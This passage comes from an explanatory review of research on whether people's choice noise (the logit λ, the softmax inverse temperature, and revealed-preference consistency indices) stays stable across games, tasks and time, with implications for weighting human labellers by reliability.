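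The infinite λ in those two games has little to do with the students' reliability, even though it sounds like perfect precision. In both games, the Nash equilibrium has players spreading their choices over several actions, and the students' choices happened to lie close to it. Rogers and colleagues note that even the finite estimates are hard to compare directly, because the effect of a given change in λ depends on how far apart the payoffs in that game are.

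The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game in which each player knew only part of what would decide the winner. Players who reason carefully enough never agree to a bet that can cost them money, yet many students kept betting. Letting λ rise over the rounds barely improved the model's fit. So precision can also hold steady over repeated play, at least within one session of one game.

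### How a group's λ can change when nobody's does

All these estimates describe groups, and a group's λ can change from game to game even if every member's λ is fixed. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves this for choices between two actions. Suppose half of a group has Ana's λ of 0.5 and the other half has Cleo's λ of 2. An analyst who assumes that everybody is alike would find this:

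| Payoff gap | Ana's group correct | Cleo's group correct | Everyone | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 62% | 58% | 1.24 |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 88% | nearly 100% | 94% | 0.69 |
| 8 | 98% | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.59 |

The true average is 1.25. On close choices the estimate is about right, because accuracy there rises almost in proportion to λ. On obvious choices Cleo's group no longer makes mistakes, so all the errors come from Ana's group and the estimate approaches 0.5. Golman calls this underestimation homogeneity bias. Under the logit rule, the estimate is always below the average of the individual values if people differ, and it falls towards the noisiest person's value as the choices become more obvious.

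Even if nobody's precision changes, a group's estimated λ can differ greatly between games, so an estimate from one game alone does not determine the estimate from another. In an experiment by Guyer and Rapoport, 214 people played a game in which one action always paid exactly 1 more than the other, and 90% of choices went to the better action. That gives a group λ of 2.2. Golman shows that the same 90% could come from a population in which half the people have a λ of about 1.4 and the other half a λ of about 461. If those people played again with all payoffs divided by 100, the estimated group λ would be 108. This split is hypothetical and isn't meant to describe the real players.

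Most games have more than two actions and payoffs that depend on how others play, so Golman also ran about 8,000 simulations of such games. The group λ was lower than the average individual λ in 93% of them, and it was 85% as large on average.

Homogeneity bias could therefore explain part of the fall in λ between games A and C. Multiplying every payoff by four widens the gaps, and in the table above, going from a gap of 1 to a gap of 4 lowers the group λ to 62% of its value. The fall would be larger in a population with more people who choose almost at random, but λ could not drop below a quarter of its value, because under the logit rule nobody gets less accurate when the gaps widen. The drop to 37% that McKelvey and colleagues found with a single λ is within this range, so on its own it would be weak evidence that anyone had changed. Their model with individual differences is important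 because it should have removed the bias, yet the central λ fell even further.

Rogers and colleagues took the same precaution with their 17 games. Their heterogeneous model gives each player a λ drawn from a range of equally likely values, and assumes that players know the range. A further version assumes that players know only about opponents less precise than themselves, so that everyone underestimates the competition. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit on which lower is better and purely random choice scores 1329:

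| Model | Parameters fitted to each game | Same parameters in all games |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same λ | 1134 | 1192 |
| Players differ in λ | 1132 | 1183 |
| Players differ and underestimate others | 1093 | 1164 |

If all players share the same λ, requiring one value across all games worsens the fit by 58 points, and Rogers and colleagues reject the restriction. Still, that single λ of 0.10 keeps about 70% of the improvement over random choice.

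Individual differences recover only 9 of the 58 points, so they don't come close to explaining why λ varies between games. They are statistically significant overall, and the best-fitting range of λ, 0 to 0.24, is as wide as it could be for its average, but they never improved the fit significantly within a single game. Allowing for mistaken beliefs about opponents helps more, though even that version fits much better when its parameters can change with the game. Some of what looks like noise in a plain model is therefore probably bad guessing about other people. A labeller who works alone has no opponents to misjudge, so the variation between games is a poor guide to the size of the variation in labelling.

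### Is the noise changing, or is the model wrong?

A λ that differs between games could also mean that the logit model is wrong. Haile and colleagues go further, proving that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game if researchers may freely choose the distribution of errors.

Goeree and colleagues give an example with two options worth 1 and 2. Suppose that a player always judges the better option correctly, but overestimates the worse one by 2 in 60% of cases and underestimates it by 3 in the other 40%. The errors average out to zero, so the player is not biased in the usual sense. But in 60% of cases the worse option seems to be worth 3, so the player picks it. By changing the percentages, a researcher could reproduce any share of mistakes.

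Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses the model so loosely. Applied work assumes that the errors on all options come independently from the same distribution, which means the better of two options must be chosen at least half the time. This answers the charge that the model forbids nothing, but the logit version can still be very flexible when researchers fit it to one game at a time. Haile and colleagues cite a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper in which each player has three actions. For any λ above a certain level, players should almost never choose one of the actions, and the model can match nearly any split between the other two as long as the equilibrium action is at least as common. An estimate of λ from such a game therefore gives little more information than one observed percentage.

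Haile and colleagues argue that a real test needs several games and the assumption that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, which they call invariance. This assumption is very close to the claim that choice noise is a stable trait of the person, and they warn that it may be too strong if errors grow with the stakes. Researchers also never test invariance alone. If they find different λs in two games, the noise may have changed, but they may also have assumed the wrong error distribution or misjudged what the players value.

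Attitudes to risk are one example. Suppose that players value winnings by their square root, a common model of risk aversion, and that their precision with respect to this value is constant. Multiplying all prizes by four then only doubles the differences in value. An analyst who measures the differences in money would see λ fall by about half, even though the players were no noisier. This could explain a good part of the change between games A and C, but a fall to a quarter would require much stronger risk aversion.

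In the Bank of Canada working paper *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2024), Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie tried to separate these explanations. They had 100 students at the University of Vienna each play 200 games of matching pennies. Each student kept the same role throughout, and one prize per player varied from game to game between 10 and 48 euros while the others stayed fixed. The researchers paid each student for one game drawn at random. With that many choices, they could estimate both how students valued money and the distribution of errors instead of assuming them.

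The errors did not follow the logit pattern. Small and very large errors were more common, and moderate ones less common, than in a logistic distribution with the same variance. The estimates pool all the players, so a mixture of careful and careless people could be part of the reason. Risk attitudes mattered less, because the students were close to risk neutral except when prizes exceeded about 40 euros. The students also overvalued whichever action was at the top of the screen, on average by about 3 euros, or 6% of the largest prize. The usual logit model would count this steady bias as noise.

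Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested each student separately. The question was whether one way of valuing money and one error distribution could account for that student's choices across the different payoffs, given how the opponents actually played. The result depended heavily on what the researchers assumed:

| Assumptions about each student | Share of students the model fails to fit |
|---|---|
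| Values money in proportion and makes logit errors | 70% |
| Only one of these assumptions | about 50% |
| Neither assumption | 30% |

Even the 30% is probably a little high, because in simulations with 200 choices per player, the test rejected about 8 to 13% of players who fitted the model perfectly, when it should have rejected 5%.

This is the best evidence from games that an individual's noise can stay constant while payoffs change. For about 40% of the students, the model failed under the usual assumptions, but with a more suitable error distribution and value of money, a single description of their noise fit all 200 games. The range of tasks was narrow, though. The students played versions of the same game in one session of about 70 minutes, and only one prize per player varied, so the experiment never multiplied all the payoffs by a common factor as McKelvey and colleagues did. A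 flexible model is also harder to reject, so a student whose choices were consistent with it may still have been noisier in some games than in others.

### The same people in two families of games

None of these experiments estimates one person's λ in several different kinds of game. Rogers and colleagues' students each played 17 games, but the analysis pools everyone's choices within each game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, followed individuals from one kind of game to another, but they measured how many steps ahead people reason. This is a different quantity from λ, because people can choose carelessly or consistently at any depth of reasoning. The study is still useful here because it tests whether another quantity that economists estimate from choices, and often treat as a property of the person, is stable across games.

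The number comes from the level-k model. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. The 116 participants, all Ohio State University undergraduates, played four "undercutting" games and six guessing games without learning any results while they played.

In the simplest undercutting game, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins 10 dollars by choosing exactly one less than an opponent who picked 4 or lower, or by choosing 4 against an opponent who picked a higher number. A level-1 player therefore picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2, while the Nash equilibrium is 1. The guessing games pay players for guessing close to a multiple of the opponent's guess. In one, a player guesses between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the guess of an opponent whose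 range is 300 to 900. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent will guess 600 on average and answers 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would guess 390, and answers 273.

People's levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games, hardly stable at all among the guessing games, and unrelated between the two:

| | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Rank reversals per preserved rank |
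|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% | 0.29 |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% | 0.89 |
| Undercutting against guessing | 27% | 29% | 1.10 |

The last column matters most for reliability weighting and similar methods. For pairs of people who differ in level, it shows the ratio of how often they swap places between games to how often they keep their order. The ratio would be near 0 if the ranking were stable and 1 if levels were drawn at random. Within the undercutting games, people kept their order more than three times as often as they swapped. Between the two families of games, they swapped slightly more often than they kept it, so picking partners for the guessing games by their level in the undercutting games would have worked no better than chance.

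The correlations show the same pattern. Georganas and colleagues used Cramér's coefficient, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The lowest value for any two undercutting games was 0.37, well above what chance would produce. Between the two families of games, the coefficient was 0.18, which chance could easily produce. Eleven of the 15 pairs of guessing games showed no significant relation.

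Part of this instability probably comes from poor measurement. Only 14% of guesses matched the exact prediction of any level above 0, so the researchers had to assign most people to the nearest level under a model with logit errors. This favours level 1, whose predictions are the vaguest. Classifying people from a single guess is also imprecise, much like estimating β from a handful of labels. Pooling all the games within each family should have helped, but the researchers still found no relation between the families.

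How the experimenters explained the task may also matter. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had earlier run the same kind of guessing game with longer instructions and a test in which participants had to work out best replies before they could start. In that experiment, 49% of guesses matched a level exactly. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the preparation prompted people to reason in steps, and that people otherwise choose among several rules of thumb depending on what the game looks like. If so, a level describes how someone handled one type of game. Labelling guidelines and practice items could similarly shape labellers' choices, so that changing the instructions would change a labeller's measured reliability.

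One result suggested a more general trait. Before the games, participants took five short tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions whose obvious answers are often wrong. People who scored higher on it had higher expected earnings across all ten games, calculated by matching their choices against everyone else's. Expected earnings are closer to a labeller's accuracy than reasoning levels are, because they measure how good the choices were, regardless of how the person made them. But the other four tests, which covered general intelligence, memory, reading emotions from people's eyes and bidding for a company, did not predict earnings. The correlation between earnings and the total score on all five tests was only 0.17.

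## Repeated economic choices: does the same person stay equally consistent?

Experiments with gifts, investments and lotteries come closer than games to showing whether a person's noise is stable, because some economists have tested the same people again after minutes, weeks or months. Many of these economists also measure consistency without a reward scale.

### Contradictions between choices

This measure comes from revealed preference theory, which works out what people want from what they choose. Suppose that Ana twice divides six tokens between herself and her best friend, at different exchange rates:

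| | A token she keeps pays her | A token she gives pays her friend | Ana's choice | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | £1 | £2 | keeps 5, gives 1 | £5 for her, £2 for her friend |
| Round 2 | £2 | £1 | keeps 1, gives 5 | £2 for her, £5 for her friend |

In round 1, the split of £2 and £5 would have cost only 4.5 tokens, so Ana apparently preferred £5 and £2. In round 2, the split of £5 and £2 would also have cost 4.5 tokens, but she turned it down. If she prefers more money to less, for herself or for her friend, no stable set of preferences explains both choices.

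The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer chains in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function can explain all of a person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy GARP.

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over dozens of choices, so economists measure how far they miss. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. In each round, Ana could only just have afforded the other split with 75% of her tokens, so at that share neither choice would show a clear preference. Her score is 0.75, and economists would say she wasted up to 25% of her budget. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another. If Ana made 18 more choices that were consistent with one another and with either of these two, she would score 19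 out of 20.

Suppose her contradiction had been tiny, with splits of £4.10 and £3.80 in round 1 and £3.80 and £4.10 in round 2. Afriat's index would rise to 0.975, but the Houtman–Maks index would still be 19. Afriat's index reflects how serious a contradiction is, but one bad slip can sharply lower the score of an otherwise careful person. A single slip lowers the Houtman–Maks index by at most one, but a trivial contradiction can lower it as much as a serious one.

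Both indices avoid two of the problems with β. We can calculate them without knowing the reward gap, meaning how much a pound is worth to Ana or how much better one split is than another. Unusual tastes also don't count as noise, so someone who always keeps everything or always gives everything away gets a perfect score.

The scores still depend on the task, because more choices create more opportunities for contradiction. Random choices also score well above zero. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) simulated 25,000 people choosing at random in 25 rounds, and their average on Afriat's index was 0.659. Some mindless behaviour scores perfectly. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults, 29 people almost always put all their tokens into the same one of two accounts. A labeller who always clicked the left-hand answer would be just as consistent, as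 long as the answers kept their positions.

### One sharing task, three displays

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues tested whether people's scores on these indices are stable in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022). They ran three experiments and reanalysed five published datasets, with over 1,600 participants in total.

In the researchers' own experiments, people recruited online divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend, much as Ana did. Each person used three displays: a graph with a line of possible splits, a slider, and a list of five splits. They went through all three twice in one sitting, so the researchers could compare their choices on the same display and across different ones.

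The first study had 53 participants and 20 choices per measurement. On Afriat's index, the ICC between displays was 0.07 in the first round of measurements and 0.36 in the second. Retest ICCs on the same display ranged from 0.28 for the slider to 0.63 for the graph. With so few people, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ICC of 0.07, for example, runs from −0.11 to 0.30.

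Nitsch and colleagues therefore preregistered a larger study with 148 new participants and 40 choices per measurement. About five months later, 97 of these people came back and did the graph version again:

| ICC | Afriat's index | Houtman–Maks index |
|---|---|---|
| Same display, graph | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Same display, list of five splits | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Same display, slider | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between displays, first measurement | 0.41 | 0.32 |
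| Between displays, second measurement | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Graph, five months apart | 0.51 | 0.53 |

By the usual cutoffs for ICCs, test-retest reliability was moderate at best and agreement between displays was poor. On Afriat's index, reliability was no better in the published datasets, which covered choices about food, risk and ambiguity. Their ICCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 on that index and from 0.16 to 0.69 on the Houtman–Maks index. No ICC in any of the eight datasets reached 0.75, the threshold for good reliability.

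Most of the low agreement between displays comes from random error in the scores rather than from the change of display. If retests on the same display agree poorly, scores from different displays can't agree closely either. On Afriat's index, the average ICC was 0.39 between displays and 0.48 for retests on the same display. Dividing 0.39 by 0.48 gives about 0.8, a rough estimate of how closely the displays would agree if the scores contained no random error. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the Houtman–Maks index. So changing the display had little effect on people's ranking on Afriat's index and somewhat more on the Houtman–Maks index. This is an easy test of whether consistency carries over between tasks, though, since all three displays showed the same kind of decision in the same sitting.

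The five-month result gives the trait view some support, because a good part of whatever the index measured in the first sitting was still there five months later. Nitsch and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the short-term retests, but each five-month score pools 80 choices, while each short-term score rests on 40. Doubling a test's length would normally raise a reliability of 0.52 to about 0.68, so people may have changed more over the five months than the similar ICCs suggest. This comparison is rough, because the doubling rule assumes that a score is an average of its parts, and Afriat's index is not.

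### Too alike or too noisy?

The low ICC, like any other, could come from noisy scores or from small differences between people. Nitsch and colleagues think small differences are the main cause.

Nitsch and colleagues first tested whether careless mistakes had obscured real differences between people. In the five-month follow-up, they let participants revise ten of the 40 choices in each block. If so, the revisions should have made people more consistent and the scores more reliable. Instead, average consistency fell slightly, and the retest ICC for Afriat's index fell from 0.52 to 0.44. This evidence is limited, because people revised only a quarter of their choices, and an earlier experiment by Breig and Feldman found that revisions did improve consistency. Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a more effective way of revising choices might have made the scores more reliable.

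They also measured how much one person's scores varied. In datasets with at least 20 choices per measurement, the typical variation was 15% of the average score on Afriat's index and 5% on the Houtman–Maks index, which they consider small. But comparing this variation with the average understates it, because even random choosers score well above zero. In the Dutch experiment, real people averaged 0.881 and simulated random choosers averaged 0.659. A variation of 15% of 0.881 is 0.13, more than half the difference between those averages. So people may well be alike, but the variation in one person's scores is not small compared with the range in which people could differ.

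In their data, the group average predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's own earlier score did. The ICCs suggest that earlier scores should predict better than this. If accuracy is measured by squared error, the two predictions should do equally well at an ICC of 0.5, and the group average should be twice as good only at an ICC of zero.

A mixture of the two predictions does better than either. At an ICC of 0.5, the best guess is halfway between the person's score and the group average, and its squared error is 25% smaller than either prediction's. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and they move estimates closer to the group average when individual scores are less reliable. If a developer's reliability scores had an ICC of 0.5, the best estimate for a labeller who scored ten points above average would be about five points above it.

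Would harder tasks separate people better? Most participants were already close to perfect consistency, which leaves little room for differences, so Nitsch and colleagues suggest trying more difficult decisions, time pressure or stress. The logit rule shows when this could work. Suppose that a third of a company's labellers have Ana's β of 0.5, a third have Ben's β of 1 and a third have Cleo's β of 2. Everyone judges 50 pairs, and nobody's β ever changes. The ICC of their accuracy would then be:

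| Reward gap | Ana's group correct | Ben's group correct | Cleo's group correct | Expected ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 56% | 62% | 0.23 |

Making a trivial task harder more than doubles the ICC for the same people. Making a difficult task harder lowers it, because everyone's accuracy approaches 50% and luck accounts for most of the differences. If labellers make mistakes on a quarter of their pairs, they are far from the ceiling that Nitsch and colleagues' participants were close to, so the low spread in the sharing task is a poor guide to the spread among labellers. But a harder task can only reveal differences in β that exist, and the fourfold difference between Ana and Cleo in the table is an assumption.

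None of the eight datasets varies difficulty on its own, but two differ in how varied their participants were. The Dutch adults came from a panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population, while an earlier experiment with a similar task used students and staff at Berkeley. Nitsch and colleagues compared the two halves of each person's choices. On Afriat's index, the ICC was 0.50 for the Dutch group and 0.26 for the Berkeley group, even though the Dutch participants made only half as many choices. This gives some support to the idea that a lack of variety among people lowers reliability. On the Houtman–Maks index, however, the order was reversed, with 0.16 for the Dutch group and 0.44 for Berkeley, possibly because each Dutch half contained only about 12 choices, so the index could take only a few values.

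### Consistency, education and wealth

The Dutch experiment is also the best case for treating consistency as a trait. Choi and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2014) argue that a measure of decision quality should be usable in many settings, especially if that quality is "a characteristic of a person that affects decisions in many different contexts". In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, and each account had a 50% chance of being the one paid out. Participants received real money for one randomly chosen round.

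About 23% of participants never violated GARP, and 45% scored above 0.95. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and people aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. After accounting for other characteristics, people on low incomes wasted up to 3.3 percentage points more of their earnings than people on high incomes, and people with little education wasted up to 2.6 points more than the highly educated. Men were somewhat more consistent than women.

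If the person in charge of a household's money scored one standard deviation higher in the experiment, the household also had 15 to 19% more wealth than others of similar income and structure. Attitudes to risk did not explain the link.

Random measurement error is unrelated to schooling or savings, so it would weaken these patterns rather than produce them. The true links are therefore probably stronger than the reported ones, and the index must measure something that persists outside the experiment, but this could be skill at the particular task. People with more education may find it easier to read a graph of possible investments, and their advantage might disappear in a task without graphs.

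Another analysis by Choi and colleagues shows that consistency is only part of good decision-making. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping them should have made no difference. When the researchers added a mirror image of every choice to the data and recalculated the scores, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, and it fell further among older people than among younger ones. Many participants had therefore been choosing consistently but in ways that were hard to justify, such as putting more money into the account with worse returns.

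Since each person took part only once, the experiment doesn't directly measure stability over time. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, tested 845 American adults for 25 behavioural biases in 2014 and again in 2017. Their tests included a version of Choi and colleagues' task. The share of biased results fell only from 43% to 42%, but the average correlation between a person's two measurements was only 0.33.

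Stango and Zinman then corrected for measurement error. They estimated how stable the error-free part of each bias was by using the person's other biases, which are correlated with it. This raised the average correlation to about 0.80. The correction assumes that the errors in different measures are unrelated, and 0.80 is an average over many biases, so the figure for choice consistency could be quite different.

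A true correlation of 0.80 would mean that there is a fairly stable trait to measure. But a developer has to weight labellers by their measured scores, which would be as unstable as the correlation of 0.33 suggests unless the developer collected much more data on each person.

### Fitted noise in choices between lotteries

In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), Hey gave people the same choices between lotteries five times. Noise faded with repetition for some of them but not for others. If labellers differ in the same way, their ranking by consistency could change during a single job, even if none of them gets worse.

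Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, repeated Hey's experiment with a similar set of lotteries. They analysed 155 people who saw 47 pairs four times each, without learning any results along the way. People made the same choice on 80.7% of repeats. The figure in Hey's experiment was 89.8%, but it counted only consecutive rounds. If we assume for simplicity that people have a favourite in every pair and always pick it with the same probability, 80.7% agreement means they pick it 89% of the time, and 89.8% agreement means 95%.

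Such inconsistency might arise because the surrounding choices change. A prize of £5 may look better after small prizes than after large ones. Spicer and colleagues tested this by showing each person some of the blocks in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to consistency, so the noise probably came from the people themselves. They were more consistent when the lotteries differed more in expected value, as the logit rule predicts.

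People also became more consistent as the experiment went on, but they didn't choose the lottery with the higher expected value more often. Instead, they increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. Choice noise fell, but a β measured against expected value would not have risen, so the two can change separately. Similarly, a labeller who adopted a shortcut, such as always preferring the longer answer, would agree with themselves more often without becoming more accurate.

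Glöckner and Pachur collected a useful dataset for studying fitted noise parameters by having 64 people make 138 lottery choices in each of two sessions a week apart. They concluded that the parameters of prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, were relatively stable. In *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) reanalysed the data with two models. Both use the logit rule, with a choice-sensitivity parameter that plays the role of β.

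For one of the models, called transfer of attention exchange, their results depended heavily on the fitting method. The correlation in choice sensitivity between the two sessions was 0.74 when they fitted each person separately, but 0.29 when they fitted the same choices with a hierarchical method, which fits everyone together and shrinks individual estimates towards the group average.

The main reason is the scale problem, which Wilcox also found in lottery choices. This model raises each prize to a power that differs from person to person. Raising the power from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles the difference in utility between €100 and €50, so roughly half the choice sensitivity would produce the same choices. At the group level, the estimates of the power and choice sensitivity had a correlation of −0.82, and the equivalent correlation in prospect theory was −0.92. Many combinations of the two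 fit almost equally well, so the data can't determine either precisely. The hierarchical method pulls such uncertain estimates strongly towards the average.

The 0.29 figure isn't necessarily correct, because shrinkage can hide real differences between people. Scheibehenne and Pachur found signs that some extreme values were real, since people with extreme estimates in one session tended to have them in the other. But a few people with very high values account for part of the 0.74. Both methods predicted choices in the second session about equally well, with average predicted probabilities less than half a percentage point apart, so predictive accuracy doesn't settle which figure is right.

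A retest correlation for fitted noise is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also say how they fitted the model. Even a high correlation might reflect a lasting attitude to money. If the exponent in each person's utility function is stable, and choice sensitivity is tied to that exponent, sensitivity will look stable too.

*Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) presents a method that accounts for such trade-offs between parameters and applies it to 86 people tested twice, a month apart. Parameters were very stable for the group, but those of a third of the individuals changed significantly.

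### Does reliability carry over to other questions?

None of these lottery studies compares a person's fitted noise across different kinds of economic task. The closest evidence comes from surveys. *Accounting For Individual-Specific Reliability of Self-Assessed Measures of Economic Preferences and Personality Traits* (Dohmen and Jagelka, 2023) reports a survey in which 651 people aged 18 to 25 answered the same 87 questions twice, about five weeks apart on average. The questions covered personality, economic preferences, abilities and well-being. The researchers measured each person's reliability by the correlation between their two sets of answers.

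They also asked people directly how sure they were that their answers described them accurately. This question came right after the personality section, but it predicted reliability throughout the survey. People who chose the top rating both times gave more stable answers on every characteristic measured. For example, the retest correlation for willingness to take risks was 0.77 among them and 0.63 among everyone else, and for self-rated mathematical ability it was 0.82 and 0.59.

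Dohmen and Jagelka suggest that reliability may be something like a trait. They measured how sure of themselves people were with a single question, and those who were sure in one wave tended to be sure in the other. The correlation was about 0.45, similar to that of other characteristics measured by a single question. Their answers to this question explained only 16% of the differences in reliability between people, which was more than any other single factor in the study but far too little for a developer to rank individuals by.

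Effort explained some of the rest. The fastest 5% of participants spent little more than two seconds per question, and the retest correlations of their main personality traits were 0.43 lower on average. Among everyone else, taking longer made almost no difference. Extra pay made people spend an average of nearly two minutes longer on the survey but didn't make their answers more reliable, because it didn't reduce the number who rushed. Someone who rushes one survey may take care over the next, so this part of reliability could easily change from one job to another.

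The measure of individual reliability also has a weakness similar to the low spread in the sharing task. It is a correlation, so it needs variation between one person's answers to different questions. Someone who is close to average in every respect has answers that vary little relative to other people's, so the same amount of random error lowers their correlation more. They would look less reliable than someone with a distinctive personality, even if both were equally noisy. The study also can't show whether reliable respondents would be good at judging which of two options is better, because its questions ask people to describe themselves.

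For choices, Dohmen and Jagelka cite Enke and Graeber's work on cognitive uncertainty, people's doubt about their own decisions. Enke and Graeber found that this doubt was correlated across choices under risk, choices between earlier and later rewards, and expectations about the future. This supports a general trait, but doubt is not the same as noise, since someone can feel sure of an answer and still give a different one the next day.

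Many of these experiments were designed to measure risk preference, so its reliability is a natural benchmark for the consistency scores. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. Questions about willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for measures based on choices, such as lottery tasks. The consistency indices, with retest reliabilities around 0.5, are therefore at least as reliable as typical choice-based measures of risk preference, though most of those retests took place within one sitting.

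Different choice-based measures of risk preference correlated at only 0.20 on average. Poor reliability seems to explain little of this, as it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how closely measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life. If choice consistency follows the same pattern, its agreement across different kinds of labelling work will probably be lower than the roughly 0.4 found between three displays of one sharing task.

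## Learning tasks: retests of the softmax inverse temperature

In most of the sharing and lottery experiments, people could see what each option paid. Psychologists who study learning hide this information, so people have to learn which option is better by trying them. They then fit a model with a precision parameter to each person's choices, and several teams have repeated the measurement on the same people weeks later.

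Many of these retests use a bandit task, named after the slot machine. In the version that Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, people picked one of two pictures, such as a bell and a clock. In some pairs, the better picture paid a dollar of game money 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each pair came up 20 times. People picked the better picture on about 70% of trials in the first session.

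### A model of learning and choosing

The simplest model has two parameters. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, write it in two steps. After each choice, the person updates Q, their estimate of what the chosen option is worth:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The next choice follows the softmax rule:

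P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

With two options, the softmax rule is the logit rule with the inverse temperature as β, except that the reward gap is the difference between the values the person has learned so far.

The experimenter knows every reward, which gives β a fixed unit that labelling data lack. But nobody observes the learned values. The researcher calculates them from α and the person's past rewards, so a mistake in α changes the gaps and therefore β. Suppose that two learners start with both values at zero, then pick A several times and receive a reward of 1 each time. Their chances of picking A again would be:

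| Rewards from A so far | α = 0.5, β = 2 | α = 0.25, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | 91% |
| Very many | 88% | 98% |

After one reward, the learners behave identically, because their choices depend only on the product of α and β. The second learner's greater precision becomes obvious only after many more rewards, and a task with 20 trials per pair and unreliable payouts doesn't provide many. A low β also makes α harder to estimate, because random choices are weak evidence of what someone has learned.

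### The same people weeks later

Schaaf and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested them twice, five weeks apart. They analysed data from 69 people who did the bandit task and 47 who did a reversal task, in which people had to notice when the better choice switched between a circle and a square. Both main models have separate learning rates for gains and losses, and the more complex one also updates the value of the option the person didn't choose.

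They fitted each model in three ways. One treats every person separately, and the other two use information about the group to steady each person's estimate. The ICCs for β were:

| | Each person separately | Prior based on the group | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, simpler model | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Bandit, complex model | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Reversal, simpler model | about 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
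| Reversal, complex model | about 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

β for the same 47 people was either completely unstable or nearly as stable as a good psychological test, depending on the analysis. In the same study, a ten-item reasoning test had an ICC of 0.60, and the personality scales had ICCs from 0.67 to 0.93. The learning rates were usually less stable than β.

Estimation error explains part of the low agreement. To find out how much, Schaaf and colleagues simulated participants who did the same tasks twice with unchanged parameters. With hierarchical fitting, the ICC for the simulated participants' β was between 0.76 and 0.90, so the tasks could have shown good reliability if the real participants had been stable.

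We can use the simulations to estimate how much people changed between sessions. Katahira and colleagues show that a retest correlation equals the agreement between people's true values in the two sessions multiplied by a factor for estimation error. The simulated people's true values agree perfectly, so their ICC measures the estimation-error factor alone. Dividing the real hierarchical ICCs by the simulated ones therefore estimates how well real people's true values agree, and gives 0.5 to 0.7. By this rough estimate, a good part of the difference in noise between people persisted after five weeks, though a good part had changed. The calculation assumes that real people learn according to the model and differ from one another about as much as the simulated people do.

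Schaaf and colleagues also excluded anyone whose accuracy fell below 55% in either session. This was sensible for estimating learning rates, but it removed the people with the noisiest choices and probably lowered the ICCs by making the remaining people more alike.

Other retests gave similar results. According to Schaaf and colleagues, *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno, 2022) found reliabilities between −0.03 and 0.64 for the inverse temperature in a reversal task, again depending on the analysis. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) retested participants on three bandit tasks after six weeks. The ICC for how strongly choices followed estimated value was about 0.47 in two of the tasks and 0.11 in the third.

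Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, retested people after two weeks on a bandit with four options, whose chances of winning and losing drifted over 200 trials. Their model has no separate β. It multiplies rewards by a "reward sensitivity" and punishments by a "punishment sensitivity", which has the same effect, because doubling every outcome doubles every learned value. It also has a lapse rate. For the 47 people in the analysis, the results were:

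| | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Lapse rate | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

The two sensitivities were about as stable as the consistency indices from the sharing tasks. The learning rates were more stable here, at 0.60 and 0.63, so β is not always the more stable parameter, although it was in Schaaf and colleagues' data.

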